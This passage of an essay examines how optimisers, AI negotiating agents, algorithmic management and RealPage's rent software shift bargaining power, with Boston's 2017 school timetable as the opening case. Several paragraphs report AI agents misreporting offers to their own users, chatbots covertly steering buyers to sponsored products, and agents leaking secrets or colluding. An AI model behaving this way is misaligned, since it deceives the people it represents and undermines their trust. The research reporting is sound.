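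The Boston School Committee voted unanimously for the change on 6 December (Boston Magazine, *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*), and the district published the new start times the next evening. The Boston radio station WBUR (2017) reported that start times would change at 105 of the city's 125 schools. The share of high schools starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27% to 94%. But 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and some would start at 7:15.

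A second report, WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), describes what this meant for individual families. The Mendell Elementary School would finish at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10, and one father calculated that his five-year-old would have to spend 11 hours a day at school. The Henderson School, which teaches disabled children alongside others, would start at 7:15 a.m. instead of 8:30. One pupil there, three-year-old Lucy Karp, needed a feeding tube and a nurse and took almost two hours to get out of the house. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children, so the Henderson parents couldn't understand why its start time had changed. The district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but didn't offer to run the scheduling program again for one school.

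### Who objected

A petition gathered more than 4,500 signatures within three days and later passed 8,000. On 13 December more than 80 people signed up to speak at a School Committee meeting, where some parents carried signs such as "Families over algorithms". One mother told the committee, "you asked us what we wanted. And you went ahead with what you wanted" (GBH, 2017). The district had consulted widely, with 17 community meetings and a survey that drew over 10,000 responses. But most families had said they wanted a start between 8 and 8:30, and the meetings hadn't shown them what would happen to their own school.

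The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan as fairer. Only 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the new timetable, just under half of each group would have started that early. The distribution would have been more equal, but every group would have had more early starts, including the Black and Latino children who already had the most. The plan looks better if high schools are included. Goodman reports that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9, a slot that only 39% of white students, the best-served group, had before.

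It is unclear how the formula accounted for fairness. Chang said the result was balanced because race had played no part in the scheduling. Goodman writes that the model optimised for a smaller gap between white and minority students. Perhaps the program did this without using race directly, but parents at the meeting could hardly have worked that out.

Ito later saw a photograph of the protesters in which nearly everyone was white, although white families make up only about 15% of the school system. But opposition wasn't limited to privileged families. The civil rights group NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee also opposed the plan. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, the two groups supported later high-school starts but argued that spreading start times equally wasn't enough to make the plan fair. Some teenagers had jobs or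 looked after younger siblings in the afternoon, and poor families would need help to cope with the change. At the committee meeting, a single mother of five said she couldn't afford after-school care even under the old timetable.

### Why the district dropped it

On 22 December Chang withdrew the timetable. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he said that the timetable would have achieved its academic goals but disrupted family life more than the district had intended. The Boston Teachers Union credited the withdrawal to two weeks of pressure, including ten meetings across the city and many calls to the mayor's office and city councillors. Activists were also planning a protest outside the mayor's inauguration on 1 January.

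Boston's timetable never became an algorithmic autocracy because families could stop it by acting together, even though no single family could get its own school's time recalculated. They had this power because elected politicians were responsible for the timetable and would have to face them again. It also helped that the times were public, like the redlining maps that Farrell and Fourcade describe, so anyone could see which schools' times had changed and by how much.

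A veto protects people from an optimiser, but it also protects any advantages they already have. In Nash's terms, the old timetable was the disagreement point, the outcome if talks failed. Families who already had a convenient start time did well under it, so they had little reason to compromise. Families with bad start times, including some whose schools finished after 4 p.m., had to keep them. The teachers' union acknowledged this even as it welcomed the withdrawal.

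The district did keep the new bus routing, which Goodman says eliminated nearly 50 routes and saved $3–5 million a year. A route change affects families much less than a two-hour change to the school day.

### What the critics and designers concluded

Ito had signed a newspaper article against the plan. The article blamed officials for the goals they had set, not the algorithm used to meet them. A few months later the MIT team asked to meet him, and he came to think that the new timetable was better overall than the old one. He believes most people would have agreed to it if they had understood its purpose, though he doubts that privileged families would have given up their start times voluntarily. He notes that the team could have added limits to rule out extreme cases, such as a school day ending at 1:30.

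His optimism about explanation is hard to test, and there is some evidence against it. The civil rights groups understood that the plan evened out start times, and they objected anyway. In The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018), David Scharfenberg called the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict" that no amount of computing power could solve.

Goodman thinks the process failed more than the program did. The district should have let people experiment with an early version of the model, and given unhappy families a tool to see how a change for their school would affect other schools. Designers could also have put more weight on keeping schedules stable. She admits that this would have meant less equity, and that those who lost out might have objected however well the district explained itself. Her proposals would have let families argue about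 the weights before December, while they could still change part of the plan without overturning all of it.

The problem of choosing the wrong target has also arisen outside Boston. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, describes an American school district that hired a company to reduce its number of bus routes with AI. The number fell from 730 to 600, and the result was reportedly a "transportation disaster". The post argues that what people decide to optimise usually matters more than how they optimise it.

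The designers drew a similar lesson. Martin told Education Week that start times are also about parents' lives, teenagers' health and equity (Sparks, 2019). K-12 Dive reported Bertsimas as saying that parents whose children lose out find it hard to see the big picture. This is true, but those parents may also see a cost that the formula left out.

Delarue and Martin tried again in San Francisco, where a state law required later school starts. They and Zhen Lian of Yale describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, they stopped looking for the single best timetable and used a rougher estimate of bus costs. Their program could then produce a timetable in tens of seconds, while the Boston one had taken half an hour. They put a few thousand good timetables in a spreadsheet, where policymakers could tick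 boxes for the constraints they cared about and see which timetables met them. The district had new start times by April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses.

This went far better than in Boston, but the spreadsheet may not be the only reason. The law made some change unavoidable, so keeping the old times was a weaker option. Schools were also teaching online during the pandemic, so families had less of a daily routine to defend. In a later survey, reported in *Surprise?* (2023), families gave the new times an average rating of 3.26 out of 5, slightly better than neutral, while the average among African American families was 2.98. The tool let the district's decision-makers explore the options, but it gave no family a veto.

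Martin's more recent work replaces the spreadsheet with a chatbot. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), language models simulated principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden utility function, who discussed start times for ten San Francisco schools with an AI system that could run an optimiser. Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated person got their ideal timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% when they had only one exchange. Conversation clearly helps an optimiser find out what somebody wants. But each conversation served only one person's utility function, so two principals who each got their ideal timetable might still want the same buses at the same time.

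## AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf

Two school principals who want the same buses could each have an AI agent bargain on their behalf, instead of having an optimiser choose between them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that such agents could make deals so easy to make that people would settle many conflicts directly and need central planners much less. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. If he is right, AI could give bargaining power to far more people than have it today. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia (2026) expresses a similar hope and describes agents as people's "faithful representatives".

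### Coase and the cost of a deal

Krier builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote about a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. As Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase* explains, Coase argued that even if the law doesn't hold the rancher responsible, the two can reach a deal that benefits both, provided that bargaining costs nothing. Suppose the cattle do $500 of damage a year and a fence costs $300 a year. A rancher who has to pay for the damage will build the fence to save $200. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer will pay for the fence instead, so the law determines who pays for the fence but not whether it is built.

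Bargaining has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the people affected, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal. If the fence contract took $250 of legal work, it would cost more than the $200 it saved. A factory with 10,000 neighbours is even less likely to reach a deal with all of them. In *AI at Your Side*, Galiani points out that Coase never accepted the name "Coase theorem", and reads Coase's 1960 paper as mainly about legal institutions and the costs of defining, enforcing and transferring rights. Krier thinks governments fall back on blunt rules because of transaction costs, and that AI agents could remove most of the costs.

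### A price for driving past

Krier imagines a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent has learned how much the parents want to avoid diesel fumes, and it posts a price for driving past. The neighbours' agents do the same. A delivery truck's agent checks the price while planning its route and decides whether to pay or go another way. If it pays, the money goes to the households automatically. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero, or even pay her to drive through.

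Krier gives no figures, but suppose the residents ask for $6 in total to let a truck use their street. If a detour would cost the driver $4, he takes the detour. If roadworks raise the cost of the detour to $15, he pays the residents $6 and saves $9, and they get a sum they prefer to a few minutes of cleaner air. A fixed rule would either ban both trips or allow both. Each household also sets its own terms and can change them the next day, which no family could do with Boston's timetable.

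### The residents' bargaining club

Bargaining is harder when one person can block a deal for everybody. In another of Krier's examples, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building needs every nearby homeowner to accept a price, so any of them could hold out for a huge payment. Krier suggests that the homeowners pool their agents in a voluntary club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software combines these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every homeowner receives the same payment.

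Krier says that residents would do best to report honestly, because an inflated figure might kill the deal and wouldn't increase anyone's payment. But it is hard to see how a club could guarantee this. Suppose Ana would accept $10,000, Ben $20,000 and Cleo $60,000. If everyone must get the same amount and nobody may lose, the price is $60,000 each. But if Cleo enters $80,000 and the developer can afford it, she gets $80,000. The club could instead accept any offer that covers the sum of the three figures ($90,000) and split it equally. If accepted, an offer of $120,000 would give each of them $40,000 whatever they had entered. But that is less than Cleo's $60,000 minimum, so she would have a reason to enter a huge figure and block the deal. Faster software doesn't remove her incentive to exaggerate under either rule.

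Krier proposes two further rules for people who hold out. Those who keep naming extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they claim. A coalition that blocks a project would have to compensate everyone who loses out because of its refusal, such as people who would have rented the new flats.

These rules would discourage bluffing, but they would also charge people who really don't want to sell. Residents of a poor street might be unable to afford a charge that residents of a rich street could pay, so the poor street could fail the test of whether people can refuse at a cost they can bear. Someone would also have to calculate what the missing flats cost everyone else, and that figure would work much like a weight in an objective function, because it would determine whether the residents could afford to refuse.

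### Inequality and starting rights

Krier expects agents to become so cheap that wealth will hardly affect who has a good one. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies, and he notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments could provide basic agents, as they do public defenders, or issue vouchers like Sweden's school vouchers.

The comparison with phones is weak because a negotiator may do worse against a stronger opponent, whereas a phone works just as well when someone else has a better one. Krier's better argument is that agents could help people without much money act together. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price. Unions and tenants' groups spend much of their effort on organising, so this would strengthen collective bargaining.

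But the price people name also depends on how badly they need money, and a free AI agent doesn't change that. Krier therefore wants some issues settled by equal votes rather than by payment, and gives neighbourhood character as an example. Yet his developer case is about neighbourhood character, and he settles it by price. Somebody would have to decide which disputes go to a vote, and that decision would matter a lot to poor residents.

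Money also matters because people's initial rights determine who has to pay. In Krier's example, the truck's operator pays the residents, as if they owned the air on their street. But trucks can generally use public roads without residents' permission, so under today's rules the residents would have to pay the operator to take a detour. If the fumes do $6 of harm and the detour costs $4, prosperous residents will pay for the detour, but residents who can raise only $3 will have to breathe the fumes.

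Medema (2020) states the Coase theorem as follows. If people are rational and bargaining is costless, they will reach an efficient outcome whatever rights they start with. But they will reach the same outcome from every starting point only under further conditions, including that wealth doesn't limit how people express what they value.

Krier accepts the point and says a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now. He would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. That is reasonable, but it means voters or judges would first have to give the asthmatic child's family a right to charge trucks. In bargaining terms, the starting right sets the disagreement point, and agents only negotiate from there.

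### Rulers who break their word

A government can promise to respect the deals people make and later seize the proceeds, because no court can force it to keep its word. Krier takes this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calls it the political Coase theorem. Krier answers that public prices would make theft and bribery more visible, and that automated audits could catch officials who abuse their power.

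Visibility helps people who can punish officials for what they see, as Boston's parents could. A ruler who doesn't have to fear elections could take what belongs to others even if everyone knew its price, and would probably control the auditing software too. Krier's answer therefore works best in countries where governments are already accountable, and he himself calls the problem tricky.

Krier would keep the state to run the courts, enforce contracts and property rights, and ban what nobody should be able to buy, such as the means to start a pandemic. He expects it to be much leaner because it would plan less. But his proposals also need public agents, taxes on claimed prices and a way to calculate the losses from a veto. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's blog, where the essay appeared, asked what would stop someone with a more powerful agent from cheating the payment system. Regulators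 would presumably need agents at least as good as those of the richest people they police. Another reader doubted that sellers would find it worthwhile to bargain with every consumer, and thought large intermediary institutions would have to do it for them.

### What economists expect

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to cut transaction costs dramatically, but they leave open whether people will be better off overall. They give several reasons why ordinary people might gain. Someone who buys a house once a decade faces professionals who do it every day, but an agent could draw on millions of past deals. Agents could also steer people away from phone contracts on which companies profit when customers misjudge their own usage. A job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave, but if both sides committed in advance to let their agents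 ask every legal question, asking would reveal nothing about the applicant.

Agents can also spend more time negotiating than people can. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027, and talk to many landlords at once. That could help poorer people who, as Muthoo observed, get worse terms because they are in a hurry. But an agent removes only the tedium of negotiating, so a tenant who has to move out by Friday will still be in a hurry.

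Deals that take little effort to make can also interfere with one another. If every applicant's agent sends out hundreds of tailored cover letters, employers have more to read and learn less from each one. A reader of Krier's essay made a related point, that some transaction costs are useful because people who bear them show that they are serious. A strike shows this about a union. If agents made strike threats effortless, employers might stop believing them.

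Lower search costs also do not guarantee lower prices. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but these differences largely persisted. Firms might respond to agents by making prices more confusing, or by using what the agents reveal to charge each customer a different amount. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe the extreme case as a "market of one", where bargaining between two parties replaces a common market price. People who now pay the same shelf price as everyone else would then pay a price that depends on how well their agent bargains.

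### Project Deal

Anthropic used an office market to test how much an agent's quality matters. Each of the 69 employees got a $100 budget and a short interview, usually under ten minutes, in which Claude asked what they wanted to buy and sell. Anthropic then ran the same market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People carried out the 186 deals from one of the all-Opus runs, and nobody knew which run was real until after a survey.

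People represented by Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku agents. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change prices or the chance of a sale.

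The conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't notice is based on the survey. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, while the others rated theirs at 4.05. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, a real preference for Opus could easily fail to reach significance, so the result doesn't prove that people can't tell the difference. But the survey let them compare all four sets of results. A customer in a real market would see only one, and would have even less reason to suspect a problem.

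The market was small, the stakes were low, and nobody was trying to exploit anyone. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents. The mixed runs were simulations, so nobody was held to a bad deal. The price gap is still good evidence that a better model can get more out of a weaker one, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared sales of the same items. It is weaker evidence of how large the gap would be between a tenant and a professional landlord.

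### Larger markets of agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a much bigger market with invented customers, built at Microsoft, in which up to 100 customer agents ordered from 300 business agents, including Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a particular dish, live music and outdoor seating at the lowest price. When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. With a more realistic search tool they did worse, though most still beat choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dish.

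When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may search better. But the result matters for Krier's argument, which relies on agents that can sift through huge numbers of possible deals.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents traded in a simulated market where sellers knew more than buyers. More of them took part than in an earlier experiment with humans, but trade was much more concentrated. Buyers' agents kept returning to sellers even when they would have earned more, on average, by not trading. This is a serious flaw in a negotiator, because a good alternative to a deal only helps an agent that is willing to walk away.

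A person who stays involved can improve the result. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations with eight models, with another AI model playing the user. Agents that could consult their user won 13.7% more on average than agents with only written instructions. About half of this gain remained if the user spoke only at the start, and none if the user just sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you". So people may have to do some of the work that agents are supposed to save them.

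### Unequal agents

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. Project Deal supports the concern about quality. Delegation can still raise total gains, as Zhu and colleagues found in their chip-trading game, but that doesn't determine how the gains are divided. Sharp and colleagues think the number of agents matters too, since a large firm could run many while a customer has one. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

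People also differ in how well they use the same agent. Project Deal found that instructions had little effect, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply-chain bargaining, cites contrary evidence from Imas and colleagues. They had different people write instructions for the same model and found that the results amplified differences between those people. The winning entry in an international competition, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), combined ordinary negotiation preparation with techniques specific to AI. An experienced negotiator might therefore keep an advantage even if everyone had the same model.

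Sharp and colleagues suggest "universal basic agency", a guaranteed minimum of AI help for every citizen, perhaps with agents legally required to act only in their users' interest. They also warn that a government that championed a single provider might lock people into it.

### Agents that serve someone else

An agent that bargains well can still serve interests other than its user's. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests may shape an agent without the user knowing. Krier expects competition to prevent this because he thinks customers will quickly identify and abandon agents that serve other interests.

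Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that customers often don't notice when a chatbot is promoting particular products. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were "sponsored". People who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top chose one 22.4% of the time. With a chatbot told to promote those books, the figure was 61.2%, and fewer than one in four of its users noticed any bias. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the figure only to 55.5%, which wasn't a significant change. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the figure was lower, at 40.7%, but even fewer users noticed the bias.

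The experiment shows only what a provider could do. A chatbot that merely showed sponsored books first had no significant effect compared with the search page. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI has tested advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for some users, Google puts them in its AI search summaries, and Anthropic says that Claude will carry none. A visible advertisement is much less worrying than secret instructions to sell. Users may also have a simple defence. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short extra request from the user removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. But people have to know to make this request.

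Agents can also fail their users even when no sponsor is involved. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), Li and Shi describe agents that leak a client's secrets or give in to false deadlines. An agent that refuses every request leaks nothing but is useless. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which builds on their work, notes that attempts to fix one of these problems tend to worsen the other. In 14.3% of the games that Pan and colleagues ran with a user present, the agent misled or pressured the user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. A person who approves a deal may therefore be relying on a false account of it. The figure doesn't prove that involving users makes agents less loyal, because an absent user can't be misled in this way.

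### Shared models and collusion

If millions of people use agents built on a few models, those agents may all make the same mistake. Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested favoured the first proposal it received, so strongly that a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. Human shoppers' biases differ, so a seller who exploits one buyer's habits may lose another, but a seller who finds a flaw in a popular model can use it on everyone who relies on that model. The preference for first proposals is well documented, but it is less clear whether sellers could exploit it on a large scale in a real market.

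Agents might also collude against the people they trade with. Shahidi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Bansal and colleagues cite later experiments in which pairs of AI agents colluded. Outside the laboratory, courts have had to consider rent-setting software that many landlords share. Krier's bargaining club makes collusion hard to police. A program that collects private figures from homeowners and issues one joint price helps them stand up to a developer, but landlords could use the same program against tenants, so the law would have to distinguish a union from a cartel even when both run identical code.

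### Whoever owns the marketplace

Shahidi and colleagues compare agents supplied by a platform to bowling shoes, which customers borrow at the alley and leave there. A shopper on Amazon or Walmart could use the shop's own agent or an independent one. The shop's agent would be convenient and have better access to the shop's data, but it might favour the shop's products and ignore cheaper ones elsewhere. Platforms have reasons to want customers to use their agents, and some already use lawsuits, technical rules and terms of service to keep outside agents away. They can also fairly complain that outside agents use data the platforms paid to produce.

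So far, there is more evidence that platforms restrict access than that people get worse deals as a result. But control of a marketplace could make the other problems worse. If agents favour the first offer they receive, a platform that decides which message arrives first can largely decide who makes the sale. Krier's remedy, that users can always switch to another agent, wouldn't help a tenant in a city where every landlord listed on one platform that admitted only its own agents.

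## Pay, work and rents set by software

Software already sets the rent or pay of many tenants and workers, few of whom have an AI agent to bargain for them. Employers use software to do a manager's job of assigning, assessing, paying and disciplining workers, a practice called algorithmic management. Large American landlords have priced flats with programs from RealPage, a Texas company. In both cases, software now sets terms that people once settled at least partly by talking to another person.

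### From a scanner to a warning

Ellie Spangler, writing for the Roosevelt Institute in 2026, describes a warehouse worker whose hand-held scanner counts the seconds between tasks. Software checks those seconds against a productivity requirement that nobody has explained to her. Once enough seconds accumulate, the software sends her a written warning, and later another.

Such a system starts by collecting data on workers. The legal scholar Veena Dubal, in *Data Laws at Work* (2025), lists their speed, movement and behaviour, which some employers also record off the job. The employer then picks an outcome, such as fast work, and a model learns from old records which patterns went with it. The software uses the model to score workers or predict what they will do, and uses the results to assign tasks or shifts, or to set pay. A low score can lead to a warning or to "deactivation", the app companies'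 word for shutting a worker's account. The system also records how workers react and uses that data in the next round.

Ride-hailing and delivery apps were among the first to work this way. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that the approach has since spread to cleaning, care work and translation. It is also common among ordinary employers. In an OECD survey that Spangler cites, 90% of American managers said they used software to monitor, assess or instruct staff, though that can include tools that only advise a manager.

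### Pay that nobody can compare

A conventional employer sets an hourly rate, or negotiates one with a union, and people doing the same job can compare their pay. Dubal describes "algorithmic wage discrimination", in which a firm uses data about its workers to pay them different amounts under rules they can't see. It may pay each worker as little as its software predicts they will accept.

Suppose Dana would deliver a parcel for €5 and Emil wouldn't do it for less than €7. A firm that needs them both and pays one rate has to offer €7 each. If it can predict what each will accept, it pays Dana €5 and Emil €7, and saves €2. Dana no longer benefits from Emil's willingness to refuse lower pay, as she did under the common rate, and she may never find out what he earns.

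An app company can make this prediction because it sees every offer its workers accept or decline, while Dana sees only her own. A union would normally demand a common rate, but it can't easily do that if its members don't know their rates differ.

Dubal points out that these systems often judge workers against their colleagues instead of a fixed standard. If a warehouse warns the slowest tenth of its staff each week, a tenth will still get a warning even if everyone speeds up by 5%. No one can avoid a warning just by meeting a target, and each person's extra effort makes the others more likely to get one. The staff would gain by agreeing to slow down together, but they would first have to know how the system chooses whom to warn.

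A pay formula is also harder to bargain over than an hourly rate, because the employer can change it after the talks end. Union members can check their payslips for a negotiated €15 an hour, but if the union negotiates a bonus that depends on a score, the employer can change how the score is calculated without changing the bonus terms in the agreement.

Workers managed by software may also have nobody to ask for a change. The worker in the American shop got a shift by walking into the manager's office, but Dubal writes that many app workers are hired, paid and dismissed with little or no meaningful human involvement. Even where there is a supervisor, they may have no power over a target that a head office or software vendor has set.

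Many app companies also treat their workers as independent contractors. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects collective bargaining, does not cover contractors. Contractors also usually lack sick pay and a guaranteed minimum wage, so they have less to live on while they hold out for a better offer.

### What drivers won in court

Access to the rules should restore some bargaining power if hidden rules are the main problem. Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, tested this by using the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to demand records of how the companies decided pay and dismissals. The App Drivers and Couriers Union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange helped them. The companies released limited data or none, and the drivers sued. After several years they won judgments that set important precedents.

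Dubal treats the litigation as a natural experiment and finds that the drivers could not turn their victories into meaningful, systematic improvement. They had learned more about the systems but had no new way to make the companies change them. As an experiment, the case is limited because it involves two companies and no comparison group. The drivers also lacked the position of a recognised union that can call a strike, and employees with such a union might gain far more from the same information.

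The effect of algorithmic management on the level of pay is harder to determine. Simet and Bacciarelli note that many app workers earn less than the minimum wage. This fits Dubal's account, but it would also happen if companies paid a flat, visible and very low rate to contractors whom minimum-wage law doesn't cover. Low earnings alone therefore don't show how much is due to the pay formula and how much to contractor status.

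Dubal concludes that lawmakers should ban harmful practices instead of only requiring companies to explain them. She compares such bans to older workplace rules such as the minimum wage, which doesn't depend on each worker's ability to investigate the payroll.

### Can an American union bargain over an algorithm?

American employers must bargain in good faith with their workers' union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. Spangler explains that it is still unclear whether this duty covers the software that sets them.

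In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that an employer had to bargain before it contracted out work that union members were already doing. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), it held that for some other kinds of business decision, an employer has to bargain only if the benefit to collective bargaining outweighs the burden on the business. The court expressly left open decisions such as automation, which were to be "considered on their particular facts".

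Employers can therefore argue that choosing software is a management decision, like choosing a product line. Unions can reply that a program which assigns shifts is a working condition. In 2024 the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act, decided that workplace surveillance can trigger a duty to bargain, which supports the unions' argument. But no ruling settles the question for management software as a whole. Spangler worries that a union could end up with the right to bargain over when shifts start but not over the algorithm that decides who works them.

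California has taken another route, through privacy law. From 1 January 2027, employers that its rules cover must tell workers about certain automated systems and explain significant decisions on request. In some cases workers can opt out. Spangler thinks these rights are weak, and her details are persuasive:

- Employers judge for themselves whether their software falls under the rules, and nobody checks.
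- Workers can't opt out of software that an employer uses solely to set pay or allocate work, provided that it works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.
- If a system makes more than four decisions about someone in a year, the employer may replace the individual explanation with average figures for similar workers.

The last of these would affect Dana badly. An app might make four decisions about her in one morning, and she could learn how it treats couriers on average but not why it offered her €5.

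Spangler proposes using these individual rights collectively. If 10,000 workers asked for their information and their union pooled the replies, the union could find patterns that no single reply would reveal and use them as evidence in contract talks. The plan is sensible, but the Uber case suggests that data is of little use without some means of pressure.

### What a union contract could secure

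A contract can go further than California's rules because a union can make the employer's promises enforceable. Spangler suggests a permanent committee of union and management representatives with the right to investigate a system independently. The employer would have to disclose the system's purpose, the data it uses and the settings that drive its decisions. Every three months, the employer would provide figures on the system's decisions and the number of successful appeals by workers. Before introducing a new system, the employer would have to check whether the results differed by race, sex or other protected characteristics.

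Such clauses would address the changing formula. A union that sees new figures every quarter can notice if bonuses fall after an update and raise the issue before the contract expires. Employers have accepted similar obligations before. Spangler notes that for decades unions in various sectors have won rights to be consulted on new technology, and sometimes to make decisions about it jointly. She admits that these agreements leave significant gaps, and she doubts that employers will agree to the clauses unless unions have enough leverage to demand them. The clauses are therefore easiest to win where workers are already fairly strong.

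Spangler would eventually like unions to bargain over data too. A warehouse's records of how fast its employees work are a by-product of their labour, and the employer can use them to train the system it later uses to evaluate those employees. A union could demand payment for that use, or refuse to let the employer sell the data. Privacy law mostly leaves consent to individual workers, who can hardly refuse if they need the job.

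### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union has tried to change app workers' legal status as well as the information they get. At a trade union meeting in Nicosia in 2025, a rider said his work paid €8–10 an hour before tax and that the company would pay nothing if he had an accident. *Zero for 27* (2026), a post by Philipp Dunkel on the blog Thoughts of European, uses the rider's case to explain the Platform Work Directive, which EU governments adopted in October 2024. Under the directive, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, that person is presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

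This matters for bargaining because an employee who turns down bad terms has more to fall back on. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the directive also gives workers rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. It bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. That ban is closer to what Dubal recommends than the other measures are, because workers can benefit from it without understanding the system.

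About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, but most are still waiting for the protections of an EU directive on platform work. The directive takes full effect only when each country writes it into national law, and the deadline was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Unions fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

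Companies can also use subcontractors to get around such a law. In Germany, the upper house of parliament has called for platforms to employ food-delivery riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support this because subcontracting is a structural problem in the trade. A rider under contract to a small subcontractor may already be an employee on paper, so the presumption of employment doesn't help much if the platform's app still assigns the work and the subcontractor has no control over it.

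### How RealPage recommended a rent

The best description of RealPage's software is in an antitrust complaint against the company. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Their amended complaint is on GovInfo, the US government's document archive. No court has ruled on its allegations, but many of them rest on quotations from the companies' own emails and training material.

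The two main programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, covered about 3 million flats. Landlords shared private data with RealPage every night, including the rents tenants paid after discounts, new applications and renewal offers. For each type of flat in a building, the software identified similar properties nearby and calculated the range of their rents. It forecast how many flats would fall vacant and how many people would apply. It then estimated how many tenants the landlord would gain or lose at each possible rent, and recommended a price.

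Every morning the building's manager could accept the recommended rent, keep yesterday's or enter a different one. The software then adjusted that rent for each flat's features, the length of the lease and the moving date. According to the complaint, this adjustment also used rivals' private data, so even a landlord who overrode every recommendation would have charged rents that partly reflected how many flats competitors expected to have empty.

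The plaintiffs allege that RealPage made it tedious to reject its rent recommendations. A manager could accept all of them at once but had to reject them one by one, giving a business reason for each. Rejections went to a RealPage adviser, who could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. Landlords could also switch on "auto-accept", which by default approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage told its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch it on with the limit set at 0%, so that it had no effect at first. The advisers then only had to persuade the landlord to raise the limit.

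Property managers could depart from the software's recommended rents, much as Ming emperors could depart from their secretaries' drafts, but the managers often did so. On average, they set a rent within 1% of the recommendation only 40–50% of the time. The plaintiffs stress that more than 85% of final rents were within 5% of the recommendation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 5% of a $2,000 rent is $100 a month, and a manager who ignored the software and watched the local market might often come that close.

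### Rules that favoured increases

An optimiser that simply maximised one building's revenue would sometimes cut rents sharply. The plaintiffs describe several "guardrails" that stopped RealPage's programs from doing so.

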